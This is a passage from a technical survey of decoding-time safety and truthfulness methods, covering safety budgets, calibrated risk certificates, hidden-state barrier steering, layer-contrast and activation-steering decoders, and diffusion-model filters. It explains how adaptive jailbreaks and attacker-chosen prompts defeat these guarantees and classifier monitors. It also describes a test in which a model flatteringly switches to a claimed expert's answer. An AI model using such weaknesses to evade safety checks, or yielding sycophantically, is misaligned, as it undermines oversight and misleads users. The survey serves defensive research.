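Einbinder and colleagues proved a limit on false interventions, not on unsafe outputs. Other researchers have stated guarantees about unsafe outputs for decoders that depend on learned classifiers, but each theorem bounds a number that a classifier computes and covers only certain decoders or prompts.

### A budget for harm

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, give the decoder a safety budget. A learned cost model scores the harm in the text as the decoder writes it, and the total cost must stay within a limit. Their method, InferenceGuard, keeps track of the unspent budget and lets each choice of text depend on it. If z is the budget before a token and c is the token's cost, the budget after the token is

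z′ = (z − c) / γ

The discount factor γ, which was 0.999 in the experiments, makes later costs count slightly less than earlier ones. Without the discount, a text that starts with a budget of 10 and incurs costs of 4 and 3 has 3 left. A next token with a cost of 1 would stay within the budget, while one with a cost of 5 would exceed it.

A second cost measures how badly the text does the user's task. Ji and colleagues make this task cost infinite for any text that has used up its budget, and they define the best decoder as the one with the lowest expected cost. They prove that if this expected cost is finite, the best decoder's outputs stay within the budget "almost surely", meaning with probability one. This is because any positive probability of overspending would make the expected cost infinite.

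The theorem requires that some decoder can stay within the budget. This condition is mild, because a decoder that refuses every request will usually meet it. Costs must also never be negative, so that budget cannot be regained once it is used. Exceeding the budget is then a prefix-determined violation. The operator must also have the best decoder, which is a demanding condition because finding that decoder would require knowing how every possible continuation of every prefix turns out.

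In practice, InferenceGuard approximates the best decoder by searching. The base model generates 128 continuations of 32 tokens each, and a guide with about 0.7 billion parameters predicts which will end within the budget. The decoder keeps the best quarter and repeats. If the guide rejects all 128, the decoder samples a second batch and continues with it even if the guide rejects all of that too. The guide was trained on the base model's responses, so it predicts how the base model would finish a text, which may differ from how the best decoder would.

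The table gives the share of responses that stayed within a budget of 10 on the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, and the average time per response. Unlike Alpaca-7B, Beaver-7B-v3 has had safety training. "Best of 200" samples 200 whole responses and uses the same budget rule to choose one.

| Method | Alpaca-7B | Time | Beaver-7B-v3 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 29.47% | 1.1 s | 75.89% | 1.2 s |
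| Best of 200 | 60.07% | 58 s | 97.76% | 58 s |
| InferenceGuard without the guide | 88.14% | 65 s | 99.7% | 39 s |
| InferenceGuard with the guide | 91.04% | 71 s | 100% | 39 s |

The best decoder would have kept every response within the budget, but about 9% of Alpaca's responses exceeded it. A refusal would probably have stayed within the budget on those prompts, so the failures come from the search. They also seem to be concentrated on particular prompts. The best of 200 Alpaca responses exceeded the budget on 40% of prompts, presumably because the base model almost never writes a response to them that stays within it. If every response had a 29% chance of staying within the budget, whatever the prompt, a set of 200 would practically always contain one that did.

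Beaver generates text within the safety limit much more often, so the same search succeeded on every test prompt. This measurement is good evidence, but not a guarantee. Even if the method had no failures on all 3,400 test prompts in the dataset, its true failure rate could be almost one in a thousand.

The experiments also depart from the theory in how they score harm. The cost model often gave negative scores, so a harmless passage could in principle restore budget that an earlier passage had used.

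### Certifying an average

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) bounds an average instead of every output. This bound has the advantage of applying to the decoder an operator actually runs, however imperfect.

The decoder checks its text one claim at a time, where a claim is roughly a sentence or line. After each claim, a guard model (a classifier such as Llama Guard 3 or ShieldGemma) reads the prompt and the text so far. If the guard's confidence that the text is safe is too low, the decoder deletes the latest claim and writes another. If it gets stuck, it adds random noise to the base model's stored calculations to produce more varied text.

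To certify this decoder, the operator runs it on calibration prompts and records a risk score for each output. The score is 1 minus the probability the guard assigns to "safe". The average score on these prompts estimates the average on all prompts of the same kind, and the certificate adds a margin for sampling error.

Suppose 500 calibration prompts give an average score of 0.02, and the operator wants 95% confidence. Kang and colleagues calculate two bounds and use the lower one. The first is the number b, above a, that solves

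a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) = ln(1/δ) / n

where a is the observed average, n is the number of prompts and δ is the accepted chance of error. With a = 0.02, n = 500 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.0060 and b is 0.039. The second bound treats the scores as if they were ten failures in 500 trials. It finds the failure rate at which ten or fewer failures would have a probability of δ/e, or 1.8%, and this rate is 0.038. The operator can therefore certify an average score of at most 3.8%. If many operators followed this procedure, at least 95% of them would get a bound that was no lower than the true average.

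Very low bounds require many prompts. If all 500 outputs had scored zero, the bound would still be 0.6%. Certifying an average of one in a million would take about three million prompts, with every output scoring zero.

An operator who tries several settings and picks the best is more likely to be misled by a lucky result. Kang and colleagues correct for this by dividing the accepted chance of error among the settings. With ten settings, each needs 99.5% confidence, and the bound in the example rises from 3.8% to 4.6%.

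### Conformal risk control

Kang and colleagues' method uses held-out examples to turn a classifier's scores into a guarantee. The best-known technique of this kind is conformal prediction. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) describes an extension of it, conformal risk control, which limits the expected value of a loss, such as the risk score above.

Conformal risk control chooses a setting rather than evaluating a fixed one. For each setting, the operator sums the losses on n calibration examples, adds the largest possible loss for the next prompt, and divides by n + 1. The method picks the least strict setting that keeps the result at or below the target. With 499 calibration prompts, losses between 0 and 1, and a target of 4%, the calibration losses can total at most 19. The rule in the previous section that allowed 24 interventions in 100 for a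 limit of 25% has the same form, since (24 + 1)/101 is just under 0.25.

The technique requires that a stricter setting never increases the loss. A filter that only blocks text meets this condition, because blocking more outputs cannot let more harm through. A decoder may not, because a stricter setting changes the text it generates, and the new text can be worse, as in the Molotov cocktail example. Kang and colleagues test each setting separately, so their bound does not need this condition.

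### Single outputs and averages

As worded, Kang and colleagues' main theorem guarantees that an individual output's risk score stays below the bound with probability at least 1 − δ. In the example, this would mean that at least 95% of outputs score below 3.8%.

The proof does not support this reading, because it uses inequalities about averages. The experiments also compare the bound with an average score. Suppose the guard gives a score of 0.2 to 10% of outputs and 0 to the rest. The average is 0.02, which is within the certified bound of 3.8% (0.038), but 10% of outputs exceed that bound.

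The difference matters to an operator because a low average can include a few very bad outputs. An average of 0.02 could mean that every output scores 0.02, or that one output in 50 is certain to be unsafe.

### When one unsafe claim condemns the whole text

Kang and colleagues also state that, without the added noise, their decoder produces the exact conditional distribution. This guarantee assumes that if the guard rejects any prefix that ends with a complete claim, it would also reject the finished output. That treats every rule as prefix-determined, so the decoder would delete a falsehood before the text could refute it.

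The decoder can distort the distribution even when the assumption holds. In the earlier example with A and B, suppose that A, B and the endings are complete claims, and that the guard rejects only unsafe endings. After A, the decoder deletes and rewrites the ending until it is safe, but never changes A. Half of its outputs therefore start with A, compared with a tenth in the exact conditional distribution.

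The proof is wrong because it rescales once, by the total probability of a safe output, while the decoder in effect rescales after every claim, by the probability that the next claim passes. The risk bound does not rely on this theorem, because calibration measures whatever text the decoder produces.

Rewriting single claims saves a lot of time. The decoder took about 7 seconds per answer, or less than 5 when it stored the guard's calculations for claims already checked. Best-of-N sampling with ten complete answers took over 40 seconds and had a higher average risk.

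Kang and colleagues tested the method with Llama 3.1 8B on two collections of harmful requests, adding text designed to jailbreak the model. Their decoder had the lowest average risk of the six methods compared. When they certified settings for an average risk of at most 10%, every setting they tested stayed below that level. They do not state how many calibration prompts they used or what confidence level they chose. (They report similar results for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, although Meta released no model of that size.)

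### Prompts chosen by an attacker

A calibrated bound holds for new prompts drawn from the same source as the calibration prompts. An attacker has no reason to draw prompts from that source.

Suppose that 490 of the 500 calibration outputs score 0 and ten score 1, and that all ten are responses to harmful requests disguised as fiction. The average is 0.02 and the bound is 3.8%, as before. An attacker who discovers the weakness sends only disguised requests, and the average score is then 100%. The certificate is still correct for the original mixture of prompts, but the attacker is using a different one.

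If no kind of prompt becomes more than ten times as common as it was during calibration, the average score can rise at most tenfold, so the operator could still certify a bound of 38%. But an attacker can exceed any such limit by sending the same prompt repeatedly, and the calibration set may not include new kinds of attack.

Kang and colleagues included attacks in their tests, which makes the results more relevant to security, but they optimized those attacks against the unprotected base model. Adaptive attackers would optimize against the protected decoder after its operator had calibrated it. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that new attack strategies could undermine the guarantee.

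InferenceGuard's theorem doesn't rely on a calibration set, so it would also cover hostile prompts if the operator had the best decoder. In practice, a search replaces that decoder, and it works worst on prompts to which the base model rarely writes a safe response. Jailbreaks are designed to make safe responses rare, and Ji and colleagues leave them to future work.

### Keeping hidden states in a safe region

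Control engineers use barrier functions to keep machines within safe limits. A barrier function is positive in the safe region and negative outside it, and a controller corrects any movement that would make the function's value fall too fast. Some researchers have applied this idea to a language model's hidden states.

In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to give positive scores to hidden states from safe responses and negative scores to those from unsafe ones. They labelled every token according to the whole response, so the harmless opening of an unsafe answer also counted as unsafe.

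Their method, BarrierSteer, acts when the current hidden state has a negative score b. It looks at how the hidden state has changed since the previous token and replaces this change with the closest change u that satisfies

∇b · u + α × b ≥ 0

Here ∇b is the gradient, which points in the direction in which the score rises fastest, and α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the hidden state is a single number, equal to its own score, and the score has fallen from 0.2 at the previous token to −1. With α = 0.01, the change must be at least +0.01, so BarrierSteer replaces the fall of 1.2 with a rise of 0.01, and the corrected score is 0.21. If the previous score had been −0.5, the corrected score would be −0.49, which is still outside the safe region.

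Tran and colleagues prove that such corrections keep a hidden state inside the learned safe region, or move it towards the region if it is outside. The proof assumes that the scores change smoothly and that a simple model of the last step describes the hidden state's movement well. With α = 0.01, the theorem guarantees only that each correction removes about 1% of the violation. Tran and colleagues state that a single correction may leave the state outside the region.

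BarrierSteer acknowledges that a safe hidden state can lead to unsafe text. The method corrects the output of one layer, and the remaining layers and token sampling come afterwards. The paper's guarantee therefore applies to a region of hidden states that a classifier has learned from examples, and the paper claims no worst-case guarantee for text.

To enforce several rules at once, BarrierSteer combines their scores into one:

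B = −(1/κ) × ln(sum over all rules k of exp(−κ × b_k))

With a large κ, B is close to the lowest score, as intended. But when Tran and colleagues combined rules against 14 kinds of harm, they used κ = 0.01. If all 14 scores are equal, B is then positive only when each score is above about 264, although training only required safe states to score above zero. The region the theorem protects may therefore contain few or no real hidden states. The method still reduced the share of harmful responses from 22.8% to 0.9% on a small Qwen model, which is a strong result, but the theorem explains little of it.

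In another test, nine standard kinds of attack succeeded 19.5% of the time against the unprotected Gemma 2 9B model and never with BarrierSteer. An attack adapted to the defence still succeeded 53% of the time. Stronger corrections also led the small Qwen model to refuse more harmless questions, from 29% to 77% when Tran and colleagues raised α from 0.01 to 1.

### A margin below the threshold

An ordinary barrier function allows a toxicity score to come as close to its threshold as it likes, so a small error could push it over. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, use a barrier Lyapunov function to keep the score a fixed distance away. One version is

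V(h) = ln(h / (h − ε))

where h is the distance between the score and the threshold, and ε is the smallest distance allowed. (This V is a penalty, unrelated to the safety value.) With ε = 0.1, the penalty is 0.4 at a distance of 0.3 and 2.4 at a distance of 0.11, and it grows without limit as the distance approaches 0.1. A controller that keeps the penalty finite therefore never lets the score reach the margin. Singh and colleagues prove that the distance never falls below its starting value or a chosen target level, whichever is smaller.

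The theorem applies to an idealized model in which a token's hidden state flows continuously through the network instead of passing through separate layers. The controller steers the last token by continuously adjusting the first, and its adjustments can be as large as necessary. The idealized model does not include random token sampling.

Even in this setting, the guarantee covers only a certified domain. Some prompts fall outside it because they start too close to the threshold or are already moving towards it too fast. The domain also excludes every point where the classifier's gradient is zero, because the controller has no direction to push in. One such point is the hidden state with the lowest possible toxicity score. The guarantee no longer holds once the hidden states leave the domain. An operator would also have to check in advance that the model's weights satisfy a further condition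 throughout the domain.

Singh and colleagues simulated a model with two tokens and claim nothing about deployed language models. Over 150 trials, the median closest distance to the threshold was 0.34 with their method and 0.08 with an ordinary barrier function, but their method's corrections were more than 50 times as large. The score crossed the margin in 1.3% of trials but never crossed the threshold. They suspect the margin crossings happened because the simulation updated the controller at intervals, while the theorem assumes continuous updates.

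### A classifier's score and actual harm

Each of the four studies measures its results with the same classifier that defines safety for its method. A bound on the classifier's score is a bound on harm only if the classifier is right, and these methods tend to let through the harmful text it misclassifies as safe.

For example, suppose that 20% of the base model's answers to a certain kind of prompt are harmful. The guard gives 90% of the harmful answers the maximum risk score and every other answer a score of zero. Out of 1,000 drafts, it rejects 180 harmful answers and passes the other 20, along with 800 harmless ones. If the decoder resamples until the guard accepts, 20 of every 820 answers it returns are harmful, or 2.4%. But because all of these answers have a score of zero, calibration on 500 prompts would certify an average risk of at most 0.6%. Using more prompts would lower the certified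 figure without making the answers any safer.

An answer can also score well on safety and still be useless. Ji and colleagues adapted the ARGS decoder to use their cost model for guidance, and 98.4% of Beaver's answers stayed within the safety budget. But the average helpfulness reward fell from 5.83 to 0.01, and one answer began "There unfortunately currently there there are isn, yet widely available strategies".

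A margin can compensate for errors of a known size. Singh and colleagues show that if a controller uses a smooth copy of a classifier, and the copy's score never differs from the original's by more than 0.03, a margin of 0.1 on the copy guarantees a margin of 0.07 on the original. The same reasoning would apply to the difference between a classifier and human judgement if someone could bound that difference for every text. Nobody has such a bound, and a classifier may give a very low score to a sexualized description that uses an unfamiliar euphemism.

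Calibration is a more practical way to account for the classifier's mistakes, because Kang and colleagues' formula works for any score between 0 and 1, including a person's verdict. An operator could ask reviewers to mark each of the 500 calibration outputs as harmful (1) or harmless (0). If they marked ten as harmful, the operator could be 95% confident that the same reviewers would mark at most 3.8% of outputs as harmful on prompts of the same kind. This bound would hold even if the guard were poor, because the reviewers would count the harmful outputs it had missed. The operator would need new reviews after any change to the model, the guard or the kind of prompts users send.

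## Experiments on truthfulness

A decoder can't determine whether a sentence is true from the sentence alone. "The capital of Washington State is Seattle" is fluent but false, and nothing in the wording reveals the error. The base model's probabilities are an unreliable guide to truth because the model learned them by predicting what people write, and people write about Seattle far more often than about Olympia, the real capital. A model that gives the wrong capital either lacks the fact or has it and fails to use it.

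Researchers use "truthful" to mean three different things: that an answer agrees with a source the user supplied, with what the model internally represents as true, or with the world. Suppose a user supplies an old report that lists 200 employees at a company, the model learned from its training data that the company has 300, and the company now has 350. The answer "200" agrees with the source, "300" with the model's internal knowledge, and "350" with the world. A checker can compare an answer with a source using only the two texts. Researchers have to interpret the model's hidden states to find out what it represents as true, and somebody has to look up the facts to find out what is true of the world.

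### Contrasting early and late layers

A language model computes each prediction in a series of layers, and the last one produces the token probabilities. Researchers can extract a provisional prediction from an earlier layer. Chuang, Xie and colleagues did this in *DoLa* (2023) with LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta. Its predictions of names and dates kept changing in the last few layers, while those of words such as "was" settled much earlier. They inferred that late layers add factual knowledge, and designed a decoder that favours what those layers add.

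At each token, DoLa picks the earlier layer whose prediction differs most from the final one. It discards every token with less than a tenth of the top token's final probability. It then scores each remaining token by

final-layer probability / early-layer probability

and rescales the scores to sum to one. Suppose the final layer gives "Seattle" 0.5 and "Olympia" 0.4, the early layer gives them 0.5 and 0.1, and no other token passes the cutoff. The ratios are 1 and 4, so DoLa gives "Olympia" a probability of 0.8.

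DoLa is meant to bring out knowledge the model already has, but the main experiment measured whether the model's answers were true. It used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. With DoLa, the share of LLaMA-7B's answers that were both true and informative rose from 26.9% to 40.8%.

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, repeated the multiple-choice version of the test on ten models and corrected the scoring. The original calculation had skipped the final rescaling, so the length of an answer could affect its score. The table shows the share of probability on the listed answers that went to true ones, using DoLa's best settings for each model.

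| Model | Without DoLa | With DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, original scoring | 41% | 64% |
| LLaMA 7B, corrected scoring | 41% | 52% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 37% | 52% |
| Llama 2 7B | 43% | 44% |
| Llama 3 8B | 49% | 49% |
| Llama 3 70B | 56% | 56% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 63% | 46% |

Only LLaMA 7B and Pythia improved substantially. Da Silva and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers tend to rise at the same layer, so an earlier layer provides little information about which answer is right.

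In newer models, the early layers may provide almost no information. *PruneCD* (2025) reports that the early-layer predictions DoLa used in Llama 3.1 8B had an average entropy of 11.75, compared with 1.37 for the full model. Entropy measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, 11.75 is almost the maximum for a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The early layer then gives every token nearly the same probability, so dividing the full model's probabilities by the early layer's barely changes the prediction.

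*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) tested DoLa on Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. On 100 TruthfulQA questions, 59% of the answers from ordinary decoding were both true and informative, compared with 58% under the best of seven DoLa settings. The test was large enough to rule out gains the size of those originally reported for DoLa, but it could have missed a gain of a few points.

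*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) describes a test on 200 wrong and 200 right answers that Mistral 7B and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model gave confidently. To qualify, a setting had to leave at least 97% of the right answers intact. The best of 24 layer-contrast settings corrected only two to four more answers than it made wrong. By contrast, *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a different method of choosing the early layer matched or beat DoLa on several models. Its tests compared the probabilities of prepared answers and did not include free-form generation.

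### Shifting internal activations

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) introduced ITI, a method that changes a model's computation before it produces token probabilities. ITI acts on attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens.

The researchers ran LLaMA-7B on 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA and recorded each head's activations, which are the numbers it outputs. For each head, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from these numbers whether the answer is true. They selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. For each of these, they calculated the direction θ that leads from the average activation on false answers to the average on true ones. While the model writes, ITI shifts the activations of the selected heads:

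new activation = activation + α × σ × θ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the activations along θ, and α, the strength of the shift, was 15.

ITI adds the same shift at every token, whatever the text is about, and a developer could even store that shift in the model's weights. It therefore makes the model more likely in general to write the kind of answer that TruthfulQA labels true, but it can't detect and correct a particular false claim.

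For Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, ITI raised a combined score for truth and informativeness from 32.5% to 65.1%. When Li and colleagues used 5% of the questions to set up ITI for LLaMA-7B, the score rose from 30.5% to 43.5%. Putting sample questions and answers in the prompt instead raised it to 49.5%.

Li and colleagues also found that probes were 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers, and concluded that the model often represents the truth internally but does not write it. This comparison overstates the gap because a probe only has to classify given answers as true or false, and could get about half of them right by guessing.

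Later results with ITI conflict. In Sun's test, the best ITI setting scored 56%, three points below ordinary decoding. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) reports that truthfulness rose only from 56.4% to 57.6% on Llama 2 7B Chat. *Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations* (2025) reports that its reproduction of ITI gave different results from the original. *REAL* (2025) introduced a better way to choose the heads, which raised truthfulness from 57.5% to 80.6% on Qwen2.5 7B, but only 32% of the answers were both truthful and informative.

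Such scores depend heavily on the model that judges the answers. Sun had several judge models score answers produced with a small trained network that adjusts token probabilities. One judge rated them 1 point better than answers from ordinary decoding, and another rated them 21 points worse. *REAL*'s improvement is too large to dismiss, but it was measured with a single judge model.

#### What the activations represent

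ITI can only bring out knowledge that the model has. *HACK* (2025) predicted that steering would mainly help with errors where the model had the relevant knowledge. It tested steering separately on those errors and on errors where the model lacked the knowledge, and reports a consistent difference in line with the prediction.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether models represent truth the same way across subjects. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using true and false statements of five kinds, including definitions, empirical facts and facts about fictional worlds. A probe trained on one kind usually worked on the others.

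These probes failed on a test of flattery. The researchers asked the model science questions, then asked again while posing as an expert who believed a different answer. The model sometimes switched to the expert's answer. The test measured whether the model kept its earlier answer, not whether that answer was correct. The probes scored about 0.55 at detecting the switches, where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did detect them, so the information was present. But shifting the model along the most general truth direction slightly reduced its accuracy, while shifting it along directions specific to one subject helped. A direction that helps a probe detect truth may therefore not help the model give true answers.

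Steering can also affect unrelated behaviour. *SteeringSafety* (2025) found few side effects in most cases, but steering against one type of hallucination caused large changes in implicit bias and political views in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Asking the model to reason before answering worked better in Sun's experiments. It raised Llama 3 8B's score from 61% to 73% on TruthfulQA and from 76% to 81% on a set of trivia questions. Qwen2.5 7B gained 16 points on the trivia questions but did not improve on TruthfulQA. This method changes the prompt and does not change the decoder.

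### Contrasting output with and without a source

*Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) addresses a different failure, in which a model ignores a document the user has supplied. When given an article stating that Argentina had won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, and asked how many times the country had won, LLaMA answered "Two".

Their method, context-aware decoding, runs the model twice at each step, once with the document and once without it. It weights each token by

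P(token | with document) × (P(token | with document) / P(token | without document))^α

and rescales. Suppose that "Two" has probability 0.5 with the article and 0.8 without it, and that "Three" has 0.4 with the article and 0.1 without it. With α = 1, the weights are 0.31 and 1.6, so "Three" becomes about five times as likely as "Two".

The main test was NQ-Swap, which pairs questions with documents in which researchers replaced the correct answer with a random name of the same type. A model scores a point for repeating the replacement. Context-aware decoding raised LLaMA 30B's score from 9.6% to 37.7%. The model therefore agreed with the source more often, which on this test means stating something false about the world.

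*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) repeats the test on newer instruction-following models. It also adds a test that rewards the opposite behaviour, using passages that contain a plausible but wrong detail. For example, one suggests that the Articles of Confederation took effect in 1780, when the correct answer is 1781. The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the expected one.

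| Model | NQ-Swap, ordinary decoding | NQ-Swap, context-aware | Misleading passage, ordinary decoding | Misleading passage, context-aware | Same questions, no passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.6% | 49.4% | 36.2% | 11.4% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51.8% | 51.1% | 36.4% | 26.6% | 44.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 49.8% | 44.4% | 34.2% | 19.8% | 36.2% |

The newer models already follow documents much better than LLaMA 30B did, and context-aware decoding no longer raises the NQ-Swap score. When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers more leniently, the method gained about 2 points on the two small models and 6 on the large one. When the passages were misleading, context-aware decoding made the answers true much less often. The models were prompted to use only the passage, so some of the wrong answers were faithful to it.

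Tao and Agrawal's own decoder ignores a passage that barely changes the prediction when the model is already confident. In their main comparison, Llama 3.1 8B with this decoder was 66% accurate when given misleading passages, compared with 60.4% without a passage. But on a subset of 100 questions, it scored 31%, compared with 50% without a passage, so it's unclear how well the decoder keeps misleading passages from changing correct answers.

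### Why calibrated models state falsehoods

Training a model only on true text does not guarantee true answers. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove a lower bound on false statements for models trained this way. The bound concerns arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday, which a model cannot infer from any rule if they are absent from its training data.

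The theorem applies to calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated in this sense if the pieces of information it generates with a given probability appear in real text at that rate on average.

Suppose half of the arbitrary facts in the training data appear only once. By a standard statistical estimate, about half of the facts in new text will then be ones the model has never seen. A calibrated model must therefore give about half of its probability to unseen statements. It can't tell which of those are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all the unseen statements it generates are false. For at least 99% of training sets, the bound is

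rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. With a million documents, perfect calibration and a negligible third term, the rate in the example is at least 0.5 − 0.007, or 49.3%.

The proof assumes that each document contains at most one such fact, that the model writes without a prompt, and that no unseen fact is much more likely than the rest. It does not cover arithmetic, which follows rules, or facts that appear repeatedly. Titles of published articles usually appear many times, so the theorem does not explain why models invent references. Kalai and Vempala also see no statistical reason for a model to contradict a document it has been given, because a filter could compare the output with the document and remove the errors.

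*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) develops the argument further by explaining why training to predict text leads to calibration. If scaling the probabilities of all the likelier outputs by a common factor would improve the model's predictions, more training would normally find that improvement. A model that never errs must therefore be poorly calibrated. But the paper concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for models trained solely to predict text, and developers can go on to train models in other ways.

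### Abstaining

A model can avoid false statements by declining to answer. For example, a program that answers from a checked list of facts and otherwise replies "I don't know" never states a falsehood. The theorem does not apply to this program because it predicts human-written text very poorly.

A decoder changes the model's probabilities and doesn't have to keep them calibrated, so the bound does not prevent it from removing false statements. But if the model can't distinguish true statements about unseen facts from false ones, a decoder that relies on the model can't either, and can remove the false ones only by withholding both. In the example, it would withhold about half of all statements about arbitrary facts. To release only the true ones, it would need information from another source, such as a database.

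Some apparent gains in truthfulness come from abstentions. TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as a true answer, and Li and colleagues found that stronger shifts produced more of these replies. Sun tested a method that subtracts a weaker model's predictions from the main model's. Strengthening the subtraction raised the share of truthful answers from 84% to 93%, but lowered the share of informative answers from 76% to 42% and the share that were both from 66% to 40%. A test that counts only correct answers has the opposite flaw, because it scores a wrong guess the same as an abstention.

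### Removing claims until a bound holds

A system can withhold only its doubtful claims instead of refusing to answer the whole question. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) does this with a proven limit on errors. The paper describes its approach as a decoding-time method, although it edits a finished draft.

GPT-4 writes an answer and splits it into separate claims. To score the claims, the system generates five more answers to the same question and counts how many contain each claim. It removes every claim that scores below a threshold and merges the rest into a new text.

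The operator sets the threshold by conformal calibration on answers that people have checked. For each checked answer, the operator records the lowest threshold at and above which all remaining claims are true. With 50 checked answers and a target of 80%, the operator sorts the recorded thresholds and uses the 41st lowest, because 51 × 0.8 is 40.8, which rounds up to 41. A new answer to a question of the same kind then has at least an 80% chance of containing no false claim.

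The bound holds even when the scores are poor, but the system then removes many more true claims. Mohri and Hashimoto checked the claims themselves using Google, so the experiment measured factual accuracy. The table gives approximate results for GPT-4.

| Task | Answers with no false claim, before | After | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short biographies | 25% | 80% | half |
| Questions typed into Google | 78% | 93% | a quarter |
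| Mathematics problems | 75% | 90% | a tenth |

Biographies lose the most because one false claim makes the whole answer false. If an answer makes 20 independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is only 36%. To reach 80%, each claim would have to be 98.9% likely to be true. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the system removed his date and place of birth and a claim about award nominations, but kept the information about his career at *The Globe and Mail*.

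*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach with newer open models that had a reference text for each question. At high targets, the filter often left an empty or useless answer. Because an empty answer counts as a success under the bound, *Calibration Is Not Verification* (2026) recommends reporting the share of empty answers alongside the share of correct ones.

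Chen and colleagues also found that the bound failed when the new questions differed from the calibration questions, or when misleading material appeared among the references. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) reports results for a related method that keeps a model's reasoning steps up to the first likely error. When the method was calibrated on arithmetic with a 5% error limit, its error rate on school word problems was 14.8%.

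Even within one task, the calibration examples can be too easy. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) describes a system that flags citations whose source does not support the claim. Real mistakes usually cite a paper on the right topic, which makes them harder to catch than the mismatched pairs used for calibration. Recalibrating on realistic mistakes restored the guarantee, but the system then flagged more correct citations for human review.

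## Experiments and deployments aimed at preventing sexual content

Every experiment on preventing sexual content depends on a definition that researchers or operators chose, because nobody can look up whether a text or picture sexualizes a person as they could look up a factual claim. The clearest measurements come from image generators, since software can detect nudity, though nudity is not the same as sexualization. A developer can steer an image generator away from sexual content during generation or block the finished picture.

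### Choosing what to count

A ban on all sexual content would cover love scenes in novels, nudes in art and questions about contraception, most of which the operators of a general-purpose service would want to allow. A ban on sexualizing people comes closer to what they want, but its boundary depends on purpose and audience. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack et al., 2022) points out that a professional artist and a four-year-old need different limits.

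Whether a picture is acceptable also depends on whether it shows a real person. A picture of an invented adult in swimwear may be acceptable when the same picture with a classmate's face is not. A classifier that has only the picture can't determine whether the person exists or consented to the picture.

OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* (CSAM is child sexual abuse material) prohibits developers, without exception, from using the company's services to sexualize anyone under 18. Applying the rule still takes judgement, because a classifier has to estimate age from appearance, and a drawn figure has no actual age.

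Tech Policy Press describes two ways to build a detector for child sexual abuse material. Some developers train a model on real abuse images, which most organizations cannot legally possess. Others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator, but this method can miss an image if the child's face is hidden or the nudity is not explicit. A more accurate nudity detector would still miss abuse without nudity, because the method only flags images that show both nudity and a child.

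Definitions of sexual content vary even between experiments that use the same software. NudeNet is a public program that finds exposed body parts in pictures. Schramowski and colleagues used it to count images with exposed genitalia, but not other provocative images. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) counts an image if NudeNet gives any of several exposed body parts, including breasts, a probability of at least 0.5. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.6 and counts body parts instead of images. A painting of a bare-breasted goddess would count in the two newer experiments but not in the first, and a sexually suggestive picture of a fully dressed person would not count in any of them.

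An operator can also define sexual content in a written rule. OpenAI recommends its gpt-oss-safeguard models for classifying content against such a rule. The operator could exempt medical advice, for example, but the model would still have to determine which texts qualify.

### Steering a diffusion model

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps, often about 50. At each step, the model predicts the noise in the current image, and the program subtracts a little of it. (Stable Diffusion, the open model in most of these experiments, works on a compressed version of the image.) To make the picture follow a prompt, the program obtains one prediction without the prompt (N) and one with it (P), then exaggerates the difference:

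prediction = N + s × (P − N)

The guidance scale s sets how strongly the prompt influences the image. Context-aware decoding amplifies a document's effect on a language model in much the same way.

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), the method of Schramowski and colleagues, adds a third prediction, U, which the model makes from a description of unwanted content. The description is a list of 20 terms, including "sexual", "nudity", "violence" and "drug use". The formula becomes

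prediction = N + s × (P − N − μ × (U − N))

Each prediction is a list of numbers, and the program calculates μ separately for each number. If P − U is at or above a threshold λ, μ is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise, μ is the size of P − U multiplied by a large constant, up to a maximum of 1. This is meant to correct only the parts of the image that the prompt is pushing towards the unwanted content.

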